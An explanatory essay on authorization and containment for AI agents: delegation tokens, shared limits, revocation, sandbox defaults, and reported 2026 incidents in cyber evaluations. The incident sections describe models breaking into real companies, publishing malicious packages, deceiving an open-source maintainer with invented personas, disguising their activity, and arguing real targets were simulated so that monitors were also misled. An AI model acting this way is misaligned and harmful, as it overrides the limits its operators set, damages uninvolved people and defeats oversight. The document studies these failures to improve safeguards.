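Attenuation means that an agent can pass on less authority than it received, but never more. Some tokens enforce this by their construction. Anyone who holds a macaroon or a Biscuit, two tokens of this kind, can add restrictions to it before passing it on, but cannot remove the ones already there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, an IETF draft, propose something similar for OAuth. Their example has three steps (the agents' roles are added here):

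1. The authorization server issues the assistant a token to read, write and send mail for 30 days. The token contains a public key, and only the assistant has the matching private key.
2. The assistant writes a second token for a mailbox agent, which permits reading and writing for about a week. It puts the first token inside the second, adds the mailbox agent's public key, and signs the result with its own private key.
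3. The mailbox agent writes a third token for a summarising agent in the same way. This one permits only reading and lasts an hour.

The mail service can check the third token using only the server's public key. It uses that key to verify the server's signature on the first token. The first token contains the key for verifying the second, and the second contains the key for verifying the third. The mail service also checks that no token permits more than the one inside it.

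If the mailbox agent wrote a token that permitted sending, the signature would be valid, but the service would refuse the token because the second token does not permit sending. The summarising agent cannot write a broader token because it has none of the private keys in the chain. Its own token contains a copy of the first token, so the draft forbids services from accepting the first token by itself.

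The agents can do all this without contacting the authorization server, which saves time and avoids giving the server a record of who received what. But every agent has to protect its key, and every service has to check the whole chain. The March 2026 version expired in September.

Few systems in use narrow authority this way. Surapani and colleagues assessed three typical arrangements: a Model Context Protocol server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a workflow between two companies. None of them narrowed authority between agents. In Bedrock, for example, a helper agent runs under a role's permissions, regardless of what the user delegated for the task.

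### What a chain of actors shows

After the handover, the records system might receive a token with these lines:

```
"sub": "employee-482",
"act": {
  "sub": "review-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" }
}
```

The record identifies the reviewing agent as the requester, the assistant as the agent that passed it the work, and the employee as the person they both act for. It does not show what limits the assistant set or whether the assistant agreed to the handover, because the authorization server writes the whole record.

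*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, would add a signed record of each handover. The record names both agents, gives the time, and can include the scope and a more detailed policy. The authorization server must sign each record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a handover on its own. A service then checks the signatures, confirms that each agent received authority before passing it on, and rejects the chain if the scope widens at any step. If the agents do not sign, these guarantees depend entirely on the server.

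Detecting a widened policy is harder than detecting a forged signature. In the draft's example, Agent A gives Agent B a policy that allows "cart_op", and B gives Agent C one that allows "inventory_check" for item 123. Read literally, C's policy permits an action that B's does not. C's policy is narrower only if everyone agrees that checking inventory is a kind of cart operation. According to the draft, comparing complex policies may be computationally intractable, and a service may rely on the server's signature instead. RFC 9396 objects raise the same difficulty, and Surapani and colleagues find it across the field.

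Long chains also make large tokens. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, and many web proxies reject headers above 8 kilobytes, so the draft recommends at most five handovers. The current version expires on 8 December 2026.

### Two agents and one purchase

Agents can exceed what the user allowed even when every handover narrows authority correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and limits each to one purchase. Neither has more authority than the first agent received, and each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items.

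If Q is the user's limit, q is the limit given to each agent and u is the number of items each one buys, attenuation guarantees only that:

q_A ≤ Q and q_B ≤ Q

The user wanted something stronger:

u_A + u_B ≤ Q

With Q = 1, both agents can have a limit of 1 and satisfy the first condition while breaking the second.

The first agent could divide the limit, giving A one purchase and B none, but then B cannot buy the item even if it finds it first. Similarly, if A and B each get half of a $100 budget, neither can buy a $60 item, even though the whole budget is unspent.

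The alternative is to keep one record of the shared limit outside both agents. This works only if checking the record and reserving part of the limit happen as one indivisible step.

| Step | Check first, update later | Check and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees that one purchase remains | A reserves the one purchase |
| 2 | B sees that one purchase remains | B finds nothing left to reserve |
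| 3 | A buys the item and updates the record | A buys the item |
| 4 | B buys the item and updates the record | A marks the reservation as used |

If A's purchase definitely fails, the system releases the reservation and B can try. Databases have supported operations like this for decades. But reservations only work if every purchase has to go through the record. If B can also use a payment card saved in a browser, it can buy without a reservation.

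### Retries after a timeout

Suppose A places the order and the shop does not respond. The shop may never have received the order, or it may have completed it and the confirmation was lost. If A orders again, it might buy a second item. Ordinary software handles this by attaching an identifier to the order and reusing it on every attempt. A shop that supports duplicate detection recognises the identifier and does not fill the order twice.

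This method relies on the program repeating the same request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools. If A first orders a black keyboard from one shop and then a grey one from another, the second shop cannot recognise the duplicate.

The shared record prevents a duplicate purchase in this case, provided the system keeps the first reservation while the outcome is unknown, because nothing is left for the second order to reserve. But if the user had allowed three purchases, the second order could reserve another of them, and the user would get two keyboards without anyone exceeding the limit. A shared limit only caps the total. Detecting that two different orders were meant to meet the same need requires judging what each order is for, which ordinary software cannot do reliably.

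Keeping the reservation can also cause problems, because an order that never gets a response could block the other agents indefinitely. Zhou and Zhang recommend asking the shop what happened to the original order, or finding a record that confirms its outcome, before releasing anything. However, some services can't report what happened to a request, and some can't cancel requests or detect duplicates.

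### Limits on combined effects

Agents can also jointly break a rule against combining actions, such as reading salary records and mailing outsiders in the same task. If one agent reads the records and another sends the message, each stays within its own permissions.

*Bounded Agents* proposes carrying the list of forbidden combinations down the chain along with the permissions. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the second agent receives:

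S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of permitted resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations. The new agent gets only the permissions in both scopes and is bound by every prohibition in either. A gateway outside the model records every agent's actions in the session and checks each new action against that history.

The paper includes a proof that permitted actions can never add up to a prohibited outcome if the list covers every such outcome, the gateway admits actions one at a time, and the list stays fixed during the session. Covering every outcome is the hardest condition to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair of actions missing from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The history also covers only one session, so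 it does not detect a forbidden combination spread over two.

On AgentDojo, turning on all the checks lowered the task completion rate of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues call limits on combined effects "the least satisfied requirement" of the seven they propose for agent authorization. They rated ten families of mechanisms against each requirement. At least one family offered substantial or complete coverage of each of the other six, but none offered more than partial coverage of this one. Two of the authors made these ratings by judging 89 sources, so the results show a gap in the literature but don't rule out a better system.

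A list of forbidden combinations also cannot fully close this gap. An assistant that may read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that none of these sources discloses alone, even though every read is permitted. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent learns to what its task requires.

### What revocation can still prevent

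Revocation withdraws all or part of a grant before it would otherwise end. What it can prevent depends on how far each action has progressed. Suppose the employee cancels the report task while the assistant is working on it.

| Stage | In the report task | What revocation can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | The report is waiting in the assistant's queue | The sending, if the system checks the grant again just before it |
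| Submitted | The mail service has accepted the report for delivery | Further requests, though only the mail service can stop this one |
| Outcome unknown | The request to the mail service timed out | A retry, though the report may already have gone out |
| Completed | The mail service has delivered the report | A second delivery |
| Information disclosed | Alice has read the report, and the assistant has a copy of the records | New reads of the records, and further sharing if the company also controls what its agents do with their copies |

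Cancelling the assistant's credential therefore does not cancel actions the assistant has already started. In the purchase example, an order with an unknown outcome may have gone through even though the grant no longer exists. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the order and of the version of the grant that authorised it. With that record, if the user later issues a new grant for one purchase, the system can account for the item that may already be on its way.

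### Which agents lose their authority

When agents have passed authority along a chain, revocation also has to reach the right agents. The delegation-chain draft by Liu and colleagues distinguishes three cases. If the user withdraws the original authorization, every token derived from it becomes invalid. If an agent withdraws one handover, every token that depends on it becomes invalid. If only one agent's token is revoked, the others are unaffected.

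A service can apply these rules only if it learns of the revocation. The draft suggests checking each token in the chain with the authorization server, sending notifications between servers, or issuing tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes. Short lifetimes are the simplest option, but an agent can do damage long before a 15-minute token expires; the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Revocation is cruder in the design by Li and colleagues, because the tokens that agents write for each other never pass through the server. If someone steals an agent's key, the server may have to revoke the original token and cut off every agent that depends on it.

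In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li proposed storing each delegation as a relation in a central graph, which a service consults whenever an agent makes a request. A relation can carry conditions, such as letting an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company network. If the condition stops holding or someone deletes the relation, the next check fails, whereas a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. An agent's request must satisfy both the graph and the company's existing rules. This works only if every service consults the graph each time and the information about conditions, such as the agent's location, is accurate. The graph does not cancel requests that a service has already accepted.

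Authority does not always follow a single chain, which is the only shape that the delegation-chain draft covers. Suppose the reviewing agent works for both the report assistant and a legal assistant, and the report assistant withdraws its delegation. Cancelling everything further down the chain would stop the legal reviews too. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that lose their authority are:

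reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted source of authority by a path of delegations, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every path to it included the withdrawn delegation. The reviewing agent keeps its authority because the path through the legal assistant remains.

The rule also applies across companies. If the reviewing agent had only one source of authority and had passed work to an agent at another firm, both agents would lose their authority. A system that tracks only its own company's agents would miss the one at the other firm.

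A system needs to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If both assistants withdraw at once, the reviewing agent should lose its authority. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately finds a remaining path through the other assistant each time, and revokes nothing. Liu, Yu and Jiang sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs. In about 21% of the sets, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

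They also tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one source. In all 320 withdrawals that left an agent with another source, VERA preserved that agent, while cancelling everything downstream cut it off. Both results follow from the definitions. The 13 out of 25 is more informative because it suggests that shared agents are common, although these were controlled workflows and not a sample of systems in use.

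VERA calculates who should lose authority but does not send the result to the services that need it. It also assumes that one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority, so it would not suit a company that requires two managers to authorise an agent jointly. Even where one path is enough, the rule can leave a cancelled task running. If both assistants had let the reviewing agent read the same folder, the agent would keep that permission after the employee cancelled the report, and could continue the review. To stop it, the records system would need a way to link each request to its task.

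## What an environment boundary is and what it assumes

An environment boundary limits what an agent's actions can affect, whether or not anyone authorised them. It matters most when the grant, which sets out what the agent may do, has failed, for example because a credential is broader than the policy or the agent keeps working after its user cancels the task. The best-known kind is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Operators also use "boundary" for an instruction to stay out of the live database, which is much weaker than a sandbox.

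### What enforces each kind of boundary

| Boundary | What enforces it | What it limits | What it leaves to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's compliance | What the agent tries to do | Every action the model takes by mistake or because of planted text |
| List of tools offered | The harness | The kinds of action the agent can request | What each tool can reach |
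| Credentials present | The services that accept them | What the agent can do in an account | Local files, and services that ask for no credential |
| File and process isolation | The operating system or a virtual machine | Which files and programs on one machine the agent can reach | Effects on other machines |
| Network rules | A firewall or proxy | Which destinations the agent can contact | What it does there |
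| Separate accounts for staging and production | The service provider | Which copy of a system a credential works on | Harm within one account, and anything the accounts share |

According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, instructions "guide behavior, but aren't enforcement". They are still worth writing, because some limits can't be expressed any other way. For example, if a bug is in the same file as the company's pricing rules, a firewall can't let the agent fix the bug while preventing it from changing the rules.

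A list of tools is stronger, since the harness can reject any call to a tool it did not offer. However, coding agents usually have a command line, and that one tool can run almost any program on the machine. The limit then has to be on what those programs can reach.

File and process isolation varies in strength. The lightest form restricts only the commands the agent runs. A container also isolates the agent's software, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic describes a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, as the strongest separation. Some tools also offer a Git worktree, a second working copy of the project. A worktree keeps two sets of edits apart but does not restrict commands or network access.

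Approval is a different control. It decides whether an action runs, whereas a boundary limits what the action can reach once it is running.

### A confined agent with a cloud token

Suppose a coding agent has to fix how a company deploys its program to the cloud. The operating system lets the agent write only in the project folder, and a firewall lets it contact only a package registry and the cloud provider. The agent also holds a token for the company's cloud account to check whether the deployment worked.

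| Possible effect | Folder limit | Approved websites | Cloud token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the developer's other files | Prevents it | No bearing | No bearing |
| Posting the code on an unapproved site | No bearing | Prevents it | No bearing |
| Starting a hundred servers | No bearing | Allows it | Decides |
| Reading customer records in the cloud | No bearing | Allows it | Decides |
| Deleting the live database | No bearing | Allows it | Decides |

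When the agent deletes the database, the deletion happens on the provider's machines, and no file on the developer's computer changes. The developer's operating system handles only a network connection. A firewall that checks only the destination can't block the deletion either without also blocking harmless status checks, because both go to the same address.

The effects that remain possible at outside services can be written as:

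⋃ P(s, C) for every service s in N

Here N is the set of services the agent can reach, C is the set of credentials it can use, and P(s, C) is the set of operations that service s allows with those credentials. The folder does not appear in the expression, so making it smaller changes nothing. The company can remove the provider from N, but then the agent cannot check its work. The company can also replace the token with one that only allows reading deployment status, which would prevent the last three effects in the table.

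P(s, C) may contain operations even when C is empty, because some services accept messages or uploads from anyone. The agent can therefore send data it has read to an approved site without any token. Anthropic warns that any isolation that allows outgoing connections can leak whatever the agent can read.

Changes inside the folder may still have effects elsewhere when someone runs the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive because other people or tools may run them later outside the sandbox. Reviewers have to catch harmful changes before release.

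Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats a control to gain more access, from authority failures, in which it exceeds its task using access it already has. Deleting the live database in this example would be an authority failure, and repairing the sandbox would not prevent another deletion because nothing in the sandbox was broken.

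### Separating staging from production

Separating the staging copy of a system from production, the version customers use, limits the harm an agent can do when it is wrong about which one it is changing. The separation is only as strong as whatever enforces it. If both copies belong to one account, a token for the whole account works on both, even if one is labeled "staging". PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it used such a token on production data.

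With separate accounts, the production service rejects the staging credential. Even if the agent is mistaken about which environment it is in, the deletion will fail as long as the agent cannot reach a production credential. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that hosted agents use separate environments for workloads that must not share data, and a dedicated OpenAI project for each application.

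Separate accounts leave several gaps. If the company fills staging with real customer records, an agent can disclose them without touching production. The two accounts may also share a domain name or a mail service, which would let a test send mail to real customers. Tested code eventually has to move into production, so the company needs a check at that point. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's machines, has such a check. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent's automated workflows wait until a person with write permission approves them, and that whoever requested the agent's work cannot approve the resulting change.

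Separation also takes money and effort, because someone has to keep the copies similar enough to production for test results to apply there. Some faults appear only with production data. A developer debugging one has a good reason to give the agent production access, and a read-only credential that expires when the task ends is then much safer than the developer's own.

### What coding agents restrict by default

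The table below is based on vendors' documentation for their coding agents, published between June and December 2026: Anthropic's pages on Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* and GitHub's page on its firewall.

| Agent | Default state | File limits | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Sandbox off | When on, commands write only in the working and temporary folders, but read almost everything | When on, no site is allowed at first |
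| Codex, on the user's computer | Sandbox on | Commands write only in the workspace, which includes temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor, on the user's computer | On for most commands in the recommended mode | Commands write in the workspace and temporary folders, and can read outside them | The user's list, plus a built-in list for packages and programming tools |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | A preview feature that the user turns on | Set by configuration | Open unless the user restricts it |
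| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on | Changes only the repository it is working in | A recommended list, mostly of package sources |

An enabled sandbox may cover only part of what the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and its local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. Codex's limits on local commands do not apply to its connectors to other services or its use of a browser. GitHub's firewall does not apply to Model Context Protocol servers or to the steps that set up the machine. Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine for fully unattended work.

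The defaults also leave users to protect their own secrets. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read credential files unless the user forbids it, since there is no built-in list of forbidden files. Cursor lets its agent read outside the workspace by default, although users have been able to require approval since October 2026. Codex's cloud version is stricter about the secrets users configure there. It makes them available while preparing the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

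Products also differ in what they do when sandboxing fails. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it fails to start, though an administrator can make the program exit instead. On a Mac, Codex does not run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy. Running without the sandbox lets work continue but removes the boundary, and an operator who expects the program to stop may not realize that the sandbox is off.

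Docker's sandboxes, which can hold agents from other vendors, block outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it. Agents inside them can still change or delete anything in the folder the user shares with them. The vendors are fairly open about such limits. Anthropic writes that its command sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary", and Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails".

### The inference from "in a sandbox" to "harmless"

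Operators often reason that an agent is in a sandbox, so nothing outside can be affected. That inference depends on six premises:

1. The operator knows every way out, and something checks each one.
2. The components that do the checking are sound against this agent.
3. Nothing inside the sandbox carries authority that works outside.
4. Separate runs share no state that they can write to.
5. What the operator and the agent believe about the environment matches its configuration.
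6. If something fails, somebody notices and acts in time.

Noticing a failure supports the weaker claim that any harm will be small, which is usually what operators need. It cannot make the conclusion literally true, because by the time anyone notices, something has already got out. A sandbox with no exits would make the third premise unnecessary, since a credential is useless to an agent that cannot reach the service, but almost no working agent has such a sandbox.

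It is hard to know every way out of an environment because useful work keeps requiring new ones. An agent needs packages, documentation and a place to send its results. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, reports that the sandbox OpenAI's models escaped in July had one permitted network path, to an internal store of software packages. Sandboxes commonly allow this kind of access. People also overlook the connection to the model itself. Unless the model runs locally, the agent sends its prompts and the files it reads to the model's provider, even if its commands run in a sandbox.

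Exceptions build up faster when several people can add them. In GitHub's firewall, an organisation and a repository can each have a list of allowed sites, and the agent may contact any site in

O ∪ R

where O is the organisation's list and R the repository's. Unlike attenuation, this arrangement lets a repository's administrator widen the boundary without asking, unless the organisation has turned off custom entries. A guide from the University of Vermont warns of something similar in Claude Code, where users can add to the sandbox's reading rules. Administrators can lock those rules, but they have to know that the lock exists.

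Whether the checking components are sound depends on the agent they have to stop. A proxy that resisted last year's model may have a flaw that a newer model can find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July incident primarily to a highly capable model that the company used only internally. A company that tests its sandbox in March and changes models in June has not tested the combination it is running, even if the sandbox is unchanged. Some checks are themselves models. Cursor uses small models to review commands that cannot run in its sandbox, and acknowledges that they can allow calls the user would have blocked.

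An agent needs some outside authority to do work outside, which conflicts with keeping that authority out of the sandbox. A common compromise is a credential broker, which keeps the secret away from the agent and adds it to approved requests, like the small program guarding the mail token in the report task. But the agent can still use the authority through the broker, so the broker also has to restrict which operations it passes on. In the cloud example, a broker that forwarded every request to the provider would forward the deletion too.

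Runs share writable state mainly because starting afresh is slow. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes how a developer can start a new sandbox or reuse an existing one with all its files and packages. Reuse avoids reinstalling everything, but it keeps whatever the previous run left behind, which may include a planted instruction or a stray credential. Two agents that share writable state can also exchange messages through it, even if nobody intended that. An operator who assessed each run alone would then misjudge the risk of running them together.

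Beliefs about the environment can be wrong when settings change or different organisations control its parts. Cursor changed its run modes twice in May 2026 and added its new reading limits in October. In Claude Code, a project's settings could once override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. A later version reversed this, so the same two settings files now have a different effect. Anthropic also warns that its standalone sandbox program can start normally without loading the user's settings. The operator can test a rule by asking the agent to attempt something forbidden and seeing whether it fails, but the result covers only that rule at the time of the test.

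An agent's false belief can matter as much. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic told Claude in some evaluations that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with a partner company. Telling an agent that a boundary exists does not create one, and may lead a well-behaved agent to treat real systems as part of an exercise.

Timely notice requires records, someone to read them and a way to stop the agent. Codex does not export activity logs unless the user turns this on. GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed change when the firewall blocks a request. This helps with failed attempts but not with harmful requests to allowed sites. Records can also exist without anyone acting on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concerns a break-in by OpenAI's models. Anthropic did not identify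 an unauthorised intrusion from January 2026 until August. Even prompt notice may come too late to stop a deployment or payment.

### Isolation and usefulness

The best argument for an imperfect sandbox is that the realistic alternatives are often worse. Without a sandbox, the user either gives the agent full access or faces frequent approval prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents fewer prompts as a main benefit of confinement. Users also tend to turn off a sandbox that gets in their way. Zed, which makes a code editor, says its defaults balance security against convenience, and notes that a sandbox is not very effective once it has been disabled.

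This is a good argument for using a sandbox, but operators can apply it too broadly. Claude Code has a mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, on the grounds that the sandbox contains them. That reasoning is sound for a command that edits project files, because the operating system confines the edit. But if a command uses the cloud token at an approved address, the sandbox does not contain its main effect, and the user no longer gets a prompt before it runs.

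Companies can keep more of both by adjusting the boundary to suit the work. OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex agents contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's cloud version has network access while it installs packages but, by default, none once the agent begins. The deployment task could also be split into stages. The agent would repair the code offline with no cloud token, and after a review, a separate step would deploy it to staging with a token that works only there. This takes longer than giving one agent everything at the start, and it works poorly when the agent can only find the fault by repeatedly deploying and reading the errors. In that case the agent needs the staging token throughout, and the company has to rely on the separation between accounts to protect production.

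## Open boundaries that relied on the agent's restraint

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The agents' route to the internet was open, so they did not have to break any isolation. Anthropic had believed the route was closed, while AISI had opened it on purpose and relied on the agents not to misuse it.

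Both organisations were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Such a task authorises the agent to attack only the systems that belong to the exercise, and the same action against a real server may be a crime.

### A connection that Anthropic believed was closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the search in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

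An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the data. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it argued that the company must be part of the exercise.

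Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which was correct. It published a malicious software package in a public registry, after noting in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

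An internal research model, the newest of the three, lost contact with its own target and broke into an unrelated company's systems. For most of the run it treated those systems as part of the exercise, but it then worked out that they had no connection to the exercise and ended the attack.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this, since it would fit a pattern of newer models behaving better. But the three models faced different scenarios, so this was not a controlled comparison. Later tests also suggest that the research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from about the point where the model had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

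The size of the search is weak evidence of how often models show restraint. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total is the number of runs in which Claude could have got online, not the number in which it came across a real target and left it alone. The search also missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

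### A connection that AISI opened on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in late July 2026. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and given the agents internet access so it could measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of Mythos 5's 17 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 17 separate decisions to attack.

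In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had isolated the agents from the rest of its systems, but separate runs could still affect each other through a public website.

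AISI had provided the connection so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that purpose or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that previously "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits. That error does not fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

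AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. However, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and some of the activity dated from 25 July.

People outside AISI limited the harm. The maintainer refused the code despite the invented supporters, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

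### Whether a trained model will infer its limits

AISI left the limits unstated, assuming that a well-trained model would work them out. To stay within them, a model has to recognise that a system or person is real, conclude that its task gives it no authority over them, and act on that conclusion while still trying to finish the task. The incidents and the experiments that followed include failures at each of these steps.

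The models could recognise real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in AISI's incident. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that a project set up for AI coding tools must be bait planted by the exercise's designers, although many real developers use such tools. In rare cases, it cited the maintainer's absence from the exercise's list of exclusions, but no list can name everyone on the internet. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue,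 which was that the maintainer was simulated.

Opus 4.7 did recognise that the company was real, but wrongly assumed it was in scope because the exercise's network could reach it and the names matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a sentence about scope might have been enough to stop it.

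Mythos 5 often failed to act on what it could state correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet.

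After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions in place. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on the question's wording.

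Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs, and five models took none. The added section, which stated explicit limits, stopped 22 of 25 attacks. These results support only a weaker claim than AISI's assumption, that a trained model usually stays within its limits, especially if someone states them. An operator with no other boundary needs the model to do so every time. Companies that hire security testers also put the scope in writing, and the testers accept this as normal.

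### Claims, instructions and enforced limits

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its models. One is to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

A model that is falsely told its environment is isolated may treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction to stay offline still applies when someone has misconfigured the network, so a model that finds itself online has a reason to stop.

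But instructions can lose their effect as an agent works. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
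| No reminder | 0% |

The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a model would have had to follow an instruction in the opening prompt for far longer than three turns. But the test inserted the reminder after the model had started acting harmfully. A model that read the same limit at the outset might never have started acting that way.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop also helps. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if it believed the environment had failed. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. Adding such an instruction takes the operator almost no effort. Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and AISI has added similar checks, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely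 to look for solutions outside its limits.

These measures still depend on the model's cooperation, so both organisations added controls that do not. Anthropic now asks its partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default and to confirm that access is off before each test. In its own tests, a classifier blocks attempts to escape the environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

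Monitoring that relies on the model's account of what it is doing can fail for the same reason as the model's restraint. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that its environment was simulated also misled them. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A firewall avoids this weakness because its rules apply regardless of the model's reasoning.

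### Restraint in newer models

Anthropic's newer models show more restraint in tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The agent at PocketOS similarly used a stray token.

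A low rate can still matter to a company that runs many agents. If p is the chance of such an action in one task, the chance of at least one in n independent tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of p = 0.031 per task, the chance of at least one failure in n = 50 tasks is about 79% if failures are independent. The true figure could be much lower, because ordinary tasks may tempt the agent far less often than a test designed to do so. But an operator who relies on restraint alone is using the model as a firewall, and a 3% failure rate would be unacceptable in a firewall.

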